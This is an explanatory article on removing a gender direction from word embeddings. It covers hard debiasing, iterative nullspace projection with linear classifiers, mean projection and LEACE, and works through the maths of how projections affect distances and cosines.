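# Removing a gender direction from word embeddings with a linear classifier, and testing whether word meaning survives

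## Word vectors and the gender direction

A word embedding assigns each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector, a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which the word occurs. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors, so software can compare words by comparing their vectors. The vectors also reflect gender associations in the training text. In a well-known embedding trained on Google News articles, *nurse* is closer to *she* than to *he*, while *captain* is closer to *he*.

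Since about 2016, researchers have tried to remove gender associations from word vectors by editing them after training. They usually find a direction along which the vectors of male-associated and female-associated words differ, then delete each vector's component along it. One way to find this direction is to train a linear classifier to predict gender from a weighted sum of a vector's entries, and use the classifier's weights as the direction. The edit can fail if gender is still recoverable from the edited vectors, or if the deletion damages information about word meaning.

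### From contexts to vectors

Linguists noticed in the 1950s that words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the word *ongchoi*. A reader who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic and served over rice, as spinach often is, will guess that it is a leafy green.

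The software package word2vec turns that guess into a training procedure. It grew out of work at Google by Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, who proposed two models. One predicts a word from its neighbours; the other, skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word. In the common form of skip-gram that Jurafsky and Martin describe, every word starts with a random vector. The program then reads through the text a few words at a time. Where it finds *jam* next to *apricot*, it treats the two as a true pair, and it draws some random words, say *Tolstoy* and *matrix*, to make false pairs with *apricot*. For a word with vector w and a candidate neighbour with vector c, it computes

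P(true neighbour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c·w)),

where c·w is the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Each training step shifts the vectors a little, so that the probability rises for *jam* and falls for the random words. Nobody needs the predictions afterwards. What people keep is the vectors, and words that share many neighbours end up close together because training has pulled them towards the same places.

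GloVe, the other widely used method, starts from counts over the whole corpus. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, count how often each word k occurs near each word i, and then fit vectors so that the dot product of i's word vector with k's context vector, plus a constant for each word, comes close to the logarithm of that count. (The fit gives rare pairs less weight and caps the weight of very frequent ones.) Their motivation was a fact about ratios. In a corpus of 6 billion words, *solid* is 8.9 times as likely to occur near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* only 0.085 times as likely. For *water* and *fashion*, which don't separate ice from steam, the ratio is close to 1. If the fit is good, then up to a constant

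(ice − steam)·k ≈ log [ P(k near *ice*) / P(k near *steam*) ].

So the difference between two word vectors summarises which contexts are more common for one word than for the other. With *he* and *she* instead of *ice* and *steam*, it summarises which words writers use more around *he* than around *she*. This is a fair part of why gender shows up as a direction.

To compare two words, people normally use cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors:

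cos(x, y) = x·y / (|x| |y|).

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the vectors' lengths keeps frequent words, which tend to have longer vectors, from looking similar to everything. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin that uses raw counts of how often words occur near *pie*, *data* and *computer*, *information* has a cosine of 0.996 with *digital* and 0.018 with *cherry*. Many researchers first scale every vector to length 1, which makes the cosine equal to the dot product.

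Large language models compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, but fixed word vectors are still useful. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), who trained new GloVe vectors on recent text in *A New Pair of GloVes*, say they are useful for languages with little text, for models that need little compute and for interpretability work. Researchers also use fixed vectors to trace stereotypes through historical writing, as in *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025), and to study what we can conclude from information decoded from language models, as in *World Properties without World Models* (2026).

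### Classifiers and projections

A linear classifier consists of a weight vector w and a threshold t. Given a word vector x, it computes w·x and labels the word "female" if the result is above t and "male" otherwise. Training chooses w and t to classify the labelled examples as accurately as possible. The points where w·x equals t form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a flat 299-dimensional surface in a 300-dimensional embedding. The weight vector is perpendicular to this boundary. Only the component of x along w affects the label, so two words whose vectors have the same component along w get the same label, even if they differ in every other respect.

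It follows that deleting this one component leaves the classifier with nothing to work on. The operation that does it is orthogonal projection. For a weight vector scaled to length 1,

x' = x − (x·w)w.

The dot product x·w measures how far x extends along w, and (x·w)w is the component of x along w. Subtracting this component gives x', which has no component along w because x'·w = x·w − (x·w)(w·w) = 0. For example, if x = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then x·w = 2, the component to remove is (1.2, 1.6), and x' = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to w. After the projection, the classifier gives every word in the vocabulary a score of zero.

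Among all the vectors with no component along w, x' is the one closest to x. This is why Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call it the least harmful linear operation that removes what the classifier used. What it does to the relation between two words x and y also follows from the formula:

x'·y' = x·y − (x·w)(y·w).

Removing the gender direction w changes the dot product of two word vectors only if both have a component along w. By this measure, two words that lean the same way along w become less similar, and two that lean opposite ways become more similar.

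### Where the first gender directions came from

The simplest gender direction is the vector for *he* minus the vector for *she*, scaled to length 1, which requires no training. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, projected the names of occupations onto this direction in the 300-dimensional Google News embedding. *Homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* were at the female end, and *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* were at the male end. They also asked US crowd workers to rate how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. The two orderings had a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would mean the same order, so the direction loosely matches the stereotypes people recognise. GloVe vectors trained on web pages ordered the occupations similarly to the Google News vectors (correlation 0.81), so the direction is unlikely to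 be specific to one news corpus or one training method.

A single pair of words gives an unreliable estimate of the gender direction. *Man* can be an exclamation, a verb (to man a station) or a word for people in general, and *woman* has none of these uses. Because of such irregularities, the difference vectors of different pairs aren't parallel. To average them out, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs, including *she* and *he*, *mother* and *father*, *gal* and *guy*, and *Mary* and *John*, and ran a principal component analysis on the ten differences. This standard technique finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (Vargas and Cotterell, 2020) gives the algebra. The procedure subtracts each pair's mean from its two members, which leaves +d/2 and −d/2, where d is the difference between them. The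 first principal component is then the unit vector g that maximizes the sum of (d·g)² over all pairs.

In the Google News vectors, this first component explained most of the variance in the ten differences, far more than the second. For ten random vectors in 300 dimensions, the variance explained by each component declined slowly and evenly. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the first component as their gender direction. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of gender cues in the language model BERT, still begins its account of bias in word vectors with this construction.

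Across 327 occupations, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average absolute cosine of 0.08 with g, which they considered substantial. For comparison, two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046. A word with a cosine of 0.08 loses well under 1% of its squared length when g is removed, so the projection changes a typical occupation's vector only slightly. The similarity between two particular words can change much more. *Receptionist* and *softball* both lie towards the female end of g, and by the same paper's measure, projecting out g and rescaling the vectors removes 67% of the similarity between them. The similarity between *pitcher* and *softball*, which comes from the game, hardly changes.

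### Hard debiasing

Hard debiasing is the name of the full procedure that Bolukbasi and colleagues built on this direction. It has three steps. The first, identify, is the principal component analysis just described. (The method allows for several directions, but one is the usual choice.)

The second step, neutralising, removes the component along g from the vector of every word on a list of gender-neutral words and scales the vector back to length 1. *Nurse* then has no component along g, but it may still be closer to one member of a gendered pair than to the other, because the two can differ in other respects. For instance, *babysit* is much closer to *grandmother* than to *grandfather*. The gap is wider than for other pairs, and part of it lies outside g.

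Equalising, the third step, deals with this. For a pair such as *grandmother* and *grandfather*, the program takes the mean of the two vectors and projects g out of it, which gives a vector ν. It then places the two words at

ν + s·g and ν − s·g, with s = √(1 − |ν|²),

where the value of s makes both vectors exactly 1 long. The two words now agree on everything except gender, and on gender they are mirror images. A neutralised word x has x·g = 0, so its dot product with either of them is x·ν, and it sits at the same distance from both. The step has to centre the pair before it sets them apart, because real pairs aren't symmetrical: in the Google News vectors *male* and *female* both fall on the female side of g, and stretching them without centring would give them the same vector.

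Equalising erases some differences in meaning between paired words. For example, "grandfather" can be a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, but "grandmother" can't be used this way, and the embedding no longer reflects this difference after equalising. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge the loss and offer a softer variant that balances removing gender information against preserving the original vectors, but it removed less of that information in their tests.

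Hard debiasing needs a list of gender-neutral words, and a linear classifier helps build it, which is a different use from the one described above. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* uses dictionary definitions to identify 218 gender-specific words, such as *brother* and *businesswoman*, in a filtered vocabulary of 26,377. It then trains a linear support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier, to tell gender-specific words from all others, and runs it over the rest of the 3 million entries. This produces a list of 6,449 gender-specific words, and all other words count as neutral. The classifier puts *king* and *queen* on the same side of its boundary because both are gender-specific. Its weight vector separates words that have a gender by definition from words that don't, and is not projected out. The direction that hard debiasing removes comes from the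 word pairs alone.

The classifier separated gender-specific words from neutral ones fairly well, though with many errors. Its accuracy was above 99%, but fewer than 1% of the examples were gender-specific, so a program that always answered "neutral" would do about as well. With both classes weighted equally, accuracy was 95%. The F-score, which combines the share of flagged words that are gender-specific with the share of gender-specific words that are flagged, was only 0.63. A stereotyped word wrongly labeled gender-specific keeps its gender component, and a word like *stepmother* would lose its gender component if the classifier missed the word. Some words have no right label, because *nursing* can mean a profession open to anyone or something only mothers do, and whether *rabbi* is gender-specific depends on the congregation.

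### Every word, or only the neutral ones

Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, objected to this dependence on hand-chosen lists. They applied x' = x − (x·g)g to every word in the vocabulary, including *he* and *she*, with no second list and no equalising. This left the vectors spanning 299 dimensions instead of 300, which they expected to make little difference to what the embedding can express. On their own measures of bias, projection mostly matched or outperformed hard debiasing.

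Projection could harm words whose meaning includes gender. After it, *he* and *she* should have nearly identical vectors, as if they were synonyms. The vectors for *man* and *woman* become close but remain distinct, because *man* has additional senses. Dev and Phillips suggest that this may do no harm, since the projection may remove only gender and leave the rest of the meaning alone. Even so, gender is part of the meaning of *queen* and *father*, and someone who wants to keep it has a reason to prefer the selective method. Dev and Phillips also tried three gentler formulas that adjust how much is removed according to the rest of the vector, with results close to those of plain projection.

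Whether to spare some words depends on the purpose of the edit. If the aim is to prevent a classifier trained on the whole table from finding gender, every word should be projected, because *he*, *king* and *brother* would otherwise keep large components along g for the classifier to learn from. Projecting every word is also simpler, since it uses one fixed matrix and doesn't require deciding which words qualify. Ravfogel and colleagues also project every word.

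Neither choice establishes that g is the right direction to remove, or that removing it is enough. Vargas and Cotterell tested one possible weakness by replacing principal component analysis with versions that can follow curved structure. They found no significant difference on tests of gender association, which supports using straight directions. Their result does not show how many such directions there are or which word pairs would reveal them. Later studies found that much gender information survives hard debiasing.

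The gender direction seems to depend on the words used to compute it. Dev and Phillips computed a second direction from common first names, by subtracting the average of ten male names from the average of ten female ones. Its dot product with the direction from word pairs was 0.809, so the two lie 36 degrees apart, although both are sensible estimates of the same thing. Projecting out one would leave the other with 59% of its length.

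Ravfogel and colleagues compared removing hand-picked directions with removing learned ones. They labelled GloVe words as male-biased or female-biased by their position along the line from *he* to *she*, and a linear classifier initially separated the two groups perfectly. After they removed ten directions, one for each of the ten pairs from the 2016 work, a newly trained classifier still got 80.7% right. When they instead removed ten directions that classifiers had learned from the labelled words, accuracy fell to 54.4%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing between two equal groups. The ten hand-picked directions included the difference between *he* and *she* that produced the labels, so the classifier that scored 80.7% must have used other directions that correlate with it and that the ten pairs did not capture.

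## How a classifier's direction is learned and projected out

The learned directions in that comparison came from iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out*. INLP starts from a list of words with gender labels, rather than the hand-picked word pairs used in hard debiasing. It trains a linear classifier to predict the labels and projects out the classifier's weight vector, w. It then trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, because removing one direction rarely removes everything that predicts gender. The nullspace of w is the set of vectors x for which w·x = 0, so projecting onto it is the same as projecting out w.

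The goal is to make a set of labelled word vectors linearly guarded, which means that no linear classifier can predict the labels more accurately than a rule that always picks the most common one. That rule is right 50% of the time for two groups of equal size and 33.3% of the time for three. The goal is fairly narrow because it covers only the words in the set and the labels they carry, and a classifier with a curved boundary may still predict gender.

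### Labels taken from the embedding

Ravfogel and colleagues used 300-dimensional GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words. They computed each word's component along *he* minus *she*, then took the 7,500 words furthest towards *he*, the 7,500 furthest towards *she*, and 7,500 neutral words with a component below 0.03. They set aside 30% of these 22,500 words for testing and split the rest into 11,025 for training and 4,725 for development.

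A word is automatically labelled male-biased if its vector lies far enough towards *he*, whatever the word means. The two gendered groups make up a tenth of the vocabulary, so they must contain many words that are gendered only by association, as well as pronouns, names and words like *brother*.

This is somewhat circular, since the direction from *he* to *she* is bound to separate groups that it was used to pick. Deleting that direction alone would not require a classifier. But a male-biased word keeps its label after *he* minus *she* is removed, so a new classifier can pick up anything else in the vectors that predicts the labels. Ravfogel and colleagues see using the direction only to supply labels as the main difference between INLP and earlier work, which tried to neutralise the direction itself.

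Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) reproduced the experiment in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* with the same random selection of neutral words, but they give the cutoff as a cosine of 0.3, ten times the original figure. This is probably an error. The average cosine for occupations in the Google News vectors was only 0.08, so a cutoff of 0.3 would count many words with an obvious gender lean as neutral.

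Words can also be labeled by their meaning rather than by where their vectors lie. AllenNLP, an open-source library for language processing, includes a version of the method among its *bias mitigators* that takes two groups of seed words, such as *man*, *king* and *brother* in one and *woman*, *queen* and *sister* in the other. The groups can differ in size, and there is no neutral group. A short list of seed words leaves the direction poorly determined, because in 300 dimensions many different boundaries separate a few dozen words equally well.

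The labels define what "gender" means for the rest of the procedure. The official code repository for INLP, *nullspace projection*, comes with a warning not to treat the released vectors as gender-neutral, because the edit relied on one relatively simple definition of gender association.

### Fitting, projecting and refitting

The classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM). For two classes, it looks for the boundary with the widest empty strip, or margin, between the groups. When some words fall on the wrong side, it trades the width of the margin against the errors. In the usual form, training minimises

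|w|²/2 + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ − t)),

where yᵢ is +1 for one group and −1 for the other. The margin is 2/|w| wide, so a short weight vector means a wide margin. The sum adds a penalty for every word that lies on the wrong side or too close to the boundary, and the constant C sets how much these penalties count.

The projection from the previous section can also be written as a matrix. For a unit vector w,

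P = I − wwᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and wwᵀ is the matrix that turns x into (x·w)w. Multiplying a word vector by P removes its component along w. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Start with the original vectors and set P to the identity, so that nothing is removed yet.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the projected vectors Px.
3. Store the direction of its weight vector.
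4. Recompute P so that it removes all the directions stored so far, and apply it to the original vectors.
5. Return to step 2, unless a newly trained classifier no longer beats guessing.

The output is a single 300 × 300 matrix. The last step is to multiply the vector of every word in the vocabulary, including the 127,500 words that had no label, by this matrix. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Gender Bias in Meta-Embeddings*, ran the public code with its default settings on word2vec, GloVe and two other embeddings. Debiasing took less than half an hour on one graphics card in every experiment.

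Step 5 should use words that the classifier did not see in training. A classifier with 300 adjustable weights can score a little above chance on its training words by fitting coincidental patterns, even when no general pattern remains. Training also returns a weight vector even when the word vectors hold no more linear information about gender. In that case, the new direction reflects noise in the training words, and projecting it out removes a dimension without removing any gender information.

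Ravfogel and colleagues ran the program for a fixed number of rounds, 35 for the GloVe vectors. That seems to be more than it needed. In their reproduction, Haghighatkhah and colleagues found accuracy close to chance after 12 rounds with three classes (34.9%) and after 14 rounds with two (50.5%). Other sources report that it takes longer. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, still found accuracy above chance after INLP had removed 20 dimensions from GloVe vectors, and Ravfogel and Elazar, in *Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP)*, a plain-language introduction to the method, report random accuracy only after 35 directions. It isn't clear why these figures differ so much, though part of the reason may be differences in how close to 50% a score must be to count as chance.

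The number of rounds also varies a lot with the data. For short biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues used 100 classifiers when the input was word counts, 150 when it was summed word vectors and 300 when it came from the language model BERT. They call the number they chose in another experiment somewhat arbitrary, and suggest adjusting it as needed, since more rounds remove more of the attribute but eventually make the vectors less useful for their intended task.

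### Why one round is rarely enough

Deleting w makes one classifier useless, but another can still predict gender because a word's gender association is spread across many directions. A vector that lies towards *he* may also lie towards men's first names, or towards topics that writers discuss more often in connection with men. A classifier that can no longer use one of these partial clues can use the others.

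The arithmetic is easiest to see with averages. Let m be the average female-labelled vector minus the average male-labelled one. After the projection, the difference between the two averages is

m' = m − (m·w)w,

which is zero only if w is parallel to m. A classifier's weight vector usually isn't, since a good classifier gives less weight to noisy clues. Suppose that the two groups differ by 2 units along each of two perpendicular directions, so m = (2, 2), and that within each group the variance along the second direction is four times as large. A classifier that weighs each clue by its reliability will choose weights in the ratio 4 to 1. Projecting out that direction turns m into about (−0.35, 1.41). The distance between the averages has fallen from 2.83 to 1.46, so about half of it is left for the next classifier.

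The best direction for predicting gender is generally different from the best direction to remove. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* proves this for linear regression, so INLP may delete more dimensions than necessary.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues analyse a further weakness of using support vector machines here. Each group of words has a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all its points. If the two hulls don't touch, the widest margin lies between their closest points, and w runs from one of these points to the other. Projecting out w moves both points to the same place, so the hulls now touch or overlap and no linear classifier can separate the groups perfectly. But words deep inside the hulls don't affect w. If most of the male-labelled words sit on one side of their hull and most of the female-labelled words on the other side of theirs, a new classifier can still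 label the great majority correctly.

Ravfogel and Elazar report that for GloVe vectors, accuracy is still 86%, far above chance, after the projection removes the first learned direction. Removing that one direction lowered accuracy more than removing three hand-picked ones. Accuracy was 98.7% after they removed the differences between *he* and *she*, *John* and *Mary*, and *father* and *mother*.

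To see what the later directions contain, Ravfogel and Elazar listed the words closest to each of the first 15 directions from the biographies, where the task was to predict the gender of the person described. The first direction seemed to capture gendered pronouns, and the third captured first names and other gendered words. Others were harder to interpret. For example, *manufacturer*, *specifications* and *addressing* were associated with biographies of men, and Ravfogel and Elazar couldn't tell whether this reflected a real difference in how people write about men and women or a coincidence in the data.

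The classifier uses whatever predicts the gender label, so if a topic is correlated with gender in the labelled words, the projection removes part of that topic as well. This is the main way a learned direction can damage word meaning, and the risk grows with the number of rounds.

A set of vectors may be guarded as a whole even though some groups within it aren't. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of biographies from many professions, where a linear classifier trained only on the nurses may predict gender well even if none can do so across all the professions. For such data, they changed step 2 so that each round trains its classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. They didn't do this for the word vectors, which had no similar set of categories.

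Several later methods avoid refitting by choosing the direction differently. Mean projection uses the difference between the group averages, R-LACE searches for the projection that most hinders the best linear classifier, and LEACE computes the smallest edit that achieves linear guarding. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) notes that INLP is still widely used, but reports better results with mean projection and LEACE.

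### Why the directions are perpendicular

Every weight vector that INLP finds is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. This follows from the way the classifiers are trained, although none of the steps above explicitly requires it.

After projecting out w₁, the program trains the next classifier on word vectors that have no component along w₁. A component along w₁ in the new weight vector wouldn't change any word's score, but it would increase |w|², which the SVM's training objective penalizes. The best weight vector therefore has no component along w₁.

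Ravfogel and colleagues give another proof, for two classes, that a linear classifier trained on the projected word vectors has a weight vector perpendicular to w₁. They assume that training starts from a weight vector of zero and uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each example. Each adjustment is a multiple of the example's vector, so the final weight vector is a sum of multiples of projected word vectors. These are all perpendicular to w₁, so their sum is too.

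This matters because a series of projections isn't generally a projection itself. Suppose w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.707, 0.707), which are 45 degrees apart. The vector (0, 1) has no component along w₁, so projecting out w₁ leaves it unchanged. Projecting out w₂ then gives (−0.5, 0.5), which has a component along w₁, the direction the first step was supposed to exclude. Repeating both steps gives (−0.25, 0.25), and each further repetition halves the vector again, so it never reaches a stable result.

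With perpendicular directions the problem disappears. For unit vectors w₁ and w₂,

(I − w₁w₁ᵀ)(I − w₂w₂ᵀ) = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ + (w₁·w₂)w₁w₂ᵀ,

and the last term is zero because w₁·w₂ = 0. The right-hand side is then the same in whichever order the two steps come, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, which is the definition of a projection. What survives is the part of each vector that lies in both nullspaces at once. The argument extends to any number of rounds, so the final matrix disables all the classifiers found on the way, and not just the last one.

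On a computer the directions are only approximately perpendicular. Training may stop a little short of the optimum, and rounding adds small errors, which build up if the program multiplies dozens of matrices together. Ravfogel and colleagues avoid the long product with a formula from the mathematician Adi Ben-Israel. In the two-class case the program adds up the matrices

Q = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + … + wₙwₙᵀ

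and projects onto the nullspace of Q. This is the right space because

x·Qx = (x·w₁)² + (x·w₂)² + … + (x·wₙ)²,

and a sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero. A vector in the nullspace of Q therefore has no component along any of the stored directions. The formula works whether or not the directions are perpendicular, so the result is a proper projection even when the assumptions of the proof fail. It is also why step 4 goes back to the original vectors each time, instead of editing vectors that earlier rounds have already edited.

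### How many dimensions 35 rounds delete

With two classes, the classifier has one weight vector, so each round removes one dimension. The experiment on GloVe vectors had three classes (male-biased, female-biased and neutral). A linear classifier then has three weight vectors, one per class, and assigns each word to the class with the highest score. INLP stacks the three into a 3 × 300 matrix W and projects the word vectors onto the subspace where Wx = 0, so each round can remove up to three dimensions. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which used INLP on language models, also notes that the number of dimensions removed per round depends on the number of classes.

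The paper's three-class SVM can supply up to three directions per round, so 35 rounds could have removed as many as 105 of the 300 dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues don't give the actual number. Ravfogel and Elazar mention 35 orthogonal directions in their introduction, which would fit one per round, but that is hard to reconcile with a three-class SVM.

Each round removes as many dimensions as there are independent vectors among the three weight vectors, and that number depends on how the classifier works. If the program trains a separate SVM for each class against the other two, the vectors are usually independent and a round removes three dimensions. In some other designs, the three vectors always add up to zero, so a round removes two. Adding up the diagonal entries of the released 35-round matrix from *nullspace projection* would show how many dimensions were removed, because this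 sum (the trace) equals the number of dimensions a projection matrix keeps. The trace would be 265 if each round removed one dimension, 230 if each removed two, and 195 if each removed three.

The difference affects how to interpret the later experiments. Testing whether INLP's effects come from removing gender or just from removing dimensions requires a comparison with removing the same number of random directions, and 35 would be too few if the true number is 105.

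The neutral class also changes what the projection removes. Neutral words lie between the other two groups along *he* minus *she*, so no single threshold on that direction can separate them from both. A classifier trained to pick out the neutral words has to rely on other properties, perhaps on whether a word refers to a person, and these may have little to do with the difference between male and female. Deleting them is necessary to hide that a word is gendered at all, but it removes more than necessary if the goal is only to hide which gender a word leans towards. With mean projection, Haghighatkhah and colleagues needed just two directions to guard all three classes, because the differences among three averages span at most two dimensions.

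### What the projection does to distances and cosines

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a limit on how far one projection can disturb the vectors. Let d be the distance between two words x and y before the projection, and d' the distance after it. Then

0 ≤ d − d' ≤ |x·w − y·w|.

The projection never moves two words further apart, and it brings them closer by at most the difference between their components along w. To prove it, Ravfogel and colleagues rotate the coordinates until w is the first axis. Rotation leaves all distances unchanged, and in the new coordinates the projection simply sets the first entry of every vector to zero. By Pythagoras' theorem,

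d'² = d² − (x·w − y·w)²,

and the limit follows from this. If two words lean equally far towards *he*, the distance between them stays exactly the same. A strongly male-biased word and a strongly female-biased one can end up much closer together.

The result is for one direction, and each further round with a perpendicular direction subtracts another squared difference from the squared distance between two words. As a rough guide, if the difference between the words is spread evenly over all 300 dimensions, deleting 35 dimensions shortens the distance by 6%, and deleting 105 shortens it by 19%.

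Ravfogel and colleagues read the limit as a sign that the projection does minimal damage to the structure of the embedding. That is fair for distances, but tests of word similarity normally use the cosine, and the limit doesn't apply to it. A small example shows how far the two can diverge. Let w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), x = (1, 2, 2) and y = (2, 1, 2). The components along w are 2.2 for x and 2.0 for y, so the projected vectors are

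x' = (−0.32, 0.24, 2) and y' = (0.8, −0.6, 2).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between x and y | 1.414 | 1.400 |
| Dot product | 8 | 3.6 |
| Length of x | 3 | 2.040 |
| Length of y | 3 | 2.236 |
| Cosine | 0.889 | 0.789 |

The components along w differ by only 0.2, so the distance can shrink by at most 0.2, and it shrinks by 0.014. The cosine falls by 0.1, as the angle between the vectors widens from 27 to 38 degrees. It falls because both vectors had a large component along w in the same direction, and these components contributed 4.4 of the 8 units of the dot product. They barely affected the distance because they nearly cancel when one vector is subtracted from the other.

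The effect is even clearer if one scales the vectors to length 1 before measuring the distance, which then grows from 0.471 to 0.649. Projection alone can never increase a distance, so the increase comes from the rescaling, which the proof doesn't cover.

There is an exact formula for the new cosine. If s is the old cosine between two words, and a and b are their cosines with w, then

new cosine = (s − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

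Statisticians use the same expression for partial correlation, the correlation that remains between two quantities after accounting for a third. The new cosine depends on the product of a and b, while the limit on distance depends only on the difference between the two components. So when two different vectors of the same length have the same nonzero component along w, removing that component lowers their cosine but doesn't change the distance between them. If their lengths differ, the cosine can rise or fall.

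The example exaggerates the effect because a and b are about 0.7. With the 0.08 typical of occupations, a cosine of 0.5 between two words that lean the same way would fall only to 0.497. A single projection therefore hardly matters for most pairs of words by either measure. It matters for names, pronouns and other words with a strong lean, and for pairs like *receptionist* and *softball*, whose similarity was small and came largely from gender. Many rounds can also add up to a noticeable change for ordinary words. The formula doesn't show whether such changes make cosines a better or worse measure of meaning, but after 35 rounds of INLP the GloVe vectors agreed more closely with human similarity ratings than before.

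## Which direction a single projection should remove

INLP needs many rounds because the direction that best predicts gender usually isn't the best one to remove. With two groups of labelled words, removing one direction is enough. Later methods differ mainly in how they find that direction and in what else they change.

### Predicting and hiding

The difference is easiest to see in least-squares regression, which can serve as a linear classifier. Let X be a matrix with one word vector per row, shifted so that the average word is zero, and let y be the list of labels, +1 for female and −1 for male. The weights that predict the labels with the smallest squared error are

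θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Xᵀy is the sum of the female-labelled vectors minus the sum of the male-labelled ones, so it points along the mean difference m (female minus male). Multiplying by (XᵀX)⁻¹ then changes this direction by giving less weight to directions in which the vectors vary a lot and by using correlations between coordinates to cancel noise.

In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the direction to remove is Xᵀy. If a projection P removes Xᵀy, the best regression weights for the projected vectors are (PXᵀXP)⁺PXᵀy, where ⁺ marks a generalised inverse. Since PXᵀy = 0, these weights are all zero, and the regression predicts the same value for every word. No projection can raise the regression's error further, because zero weights are possible under any projection.

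INLP would start by removing θ instead. The two directions agree only in special cases, such as when the vectors vary equally in all directions. The problem is how INLP chooses each direction, not that it repeats the projection. The same paper proves that INLP would be optimal if each round picked the unit vector with the largest covariance with the labels, rather than the most accurate predictor. For two groups, that unit vector is Xᵀy scaled to length 1.

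### An example with two coordinates

In an invented two-dimensional embedding, half the words have a female label and scatter around (1, 0), and the other half have a male label and scatter around (−1, 0). Within each group, the scatter is Gaussian, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two coordinates and a variance of 1 in each.

The second coordinate averages 0 in both groups, so on its own it says nothing about gender. The best classifier uses it all the same. A word's first coordinate is 1 or −1 plus noise, and because of the correlation, 0.8 times the second coordinate is a good estimate of that noise. Subtracting it gives the score

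x₁ − 0.8x₂,

which still averages 1 for one group and −1 for the other, but the noise variance has dropped from 1 to 0.36. A threshold at zero on the first coordinate alone gets 84% of words right. With the corrected score it gets 95%.

The classifier's weight vector therefore points along (1, −0.8), 39 degrees away from the mean difference. Projecting it out leaves each word's component along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, 1). The group averages still differ along that direction, and a new classifier classifies 68% of the words correctly. All the words now lie on one line, so INLP's second round can hide gender only by moving every word to the same point, which deletes the whole plane.

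The mean difference is (2, 0). Projecting it out deletes the first coordinate and leaves the second, which has the same distribution in both groups, so a single projection reduces accuracy to 50%. This direction predicts the group less accurately than the classifier's direction does (84% against 95%), but it is the right one to remove. Even a curved boundary would do no better than chance afterwards, because the two groups in this example have the same spread, unlike groups of real word vectors.

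### Mean projection

Mean projection is the method that removes m:

x' = x − (x·m)m / |m|².

Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed removing the direction that runs between the means of the two groups. They reasoned that a linear classifier is least able to separate groups with similar distributions, and that the mean is one of a distribution's most characteristic features. The method needs no training, only an average for each group. They mention that researchers studying how the brain responds to words had independently developed a very similar method.

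Their argument was partly intuitive. *LEACE* (2023), a paper by researchers at the non-profit group EleutherAI and elsewhere, proves that a set of vectors is linearly guarded exactly when all groups have the same average vector. The proof concerns convex losses, the kind of penalty that training programs normally minimise. With a convex loss, the average penalty over several scores is never smaller than the penalty at the average score, so replacing every word's score with its group's average can only lower the loss or leave it unchanged. If the groups have the same average vector, a linear classifier also gives them the same average score, so after this replacement every word has the same score. No linear classifier can therefore have a lower loss than the best constant answer.

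In a blog post, EleutherAI proves that a linear classifier can beat a constant answer only if its weight vector has a positive dot product with m, and that a classifier with any such vector will beat it, given a suitable scale and threshold. So if the averages differ at all, half of all directions give some information about gender.

Let m be the difference between the two groups' average vectors. A linear edit with matrix P changes this difference to Pm, so it must satisfy Pm = 0 to make the averages equal. An orthogonal projection that removes one direction can do this only by removing the direction of m. Spectral attribute removal, which starts from the covariance between vectors and labels, is the same operation when there are two groups.

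### Outliers and the Tukey median

The proof covers convex losses but not accuracy, and with outliers a classifier can be accurate even though its convex loss is high. Suppose that 5% of the female-labelled words in the example sit at (1, 20). They move the female average from (1, 0) to (1, 1), so m becomes (2, 1), and mean projection removes a direction 27 degrees away from the right one. The two averages are then equal, but a threshold at zero still labels about 75% of the words correctly. Training with a convex loss wouldn't find this classifier because the penalty for the outliers would be too large, but someone who dropped the outliers before training would find it easily.

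How much this matters depends on the data. If all vectors have length 1 and a group contains 7,500 words, replacing one word moves the average by at most 2/7,500. Replacing one word can move the average much further if the group is a seed list of twenty words, or if some vectors are much longer than others.

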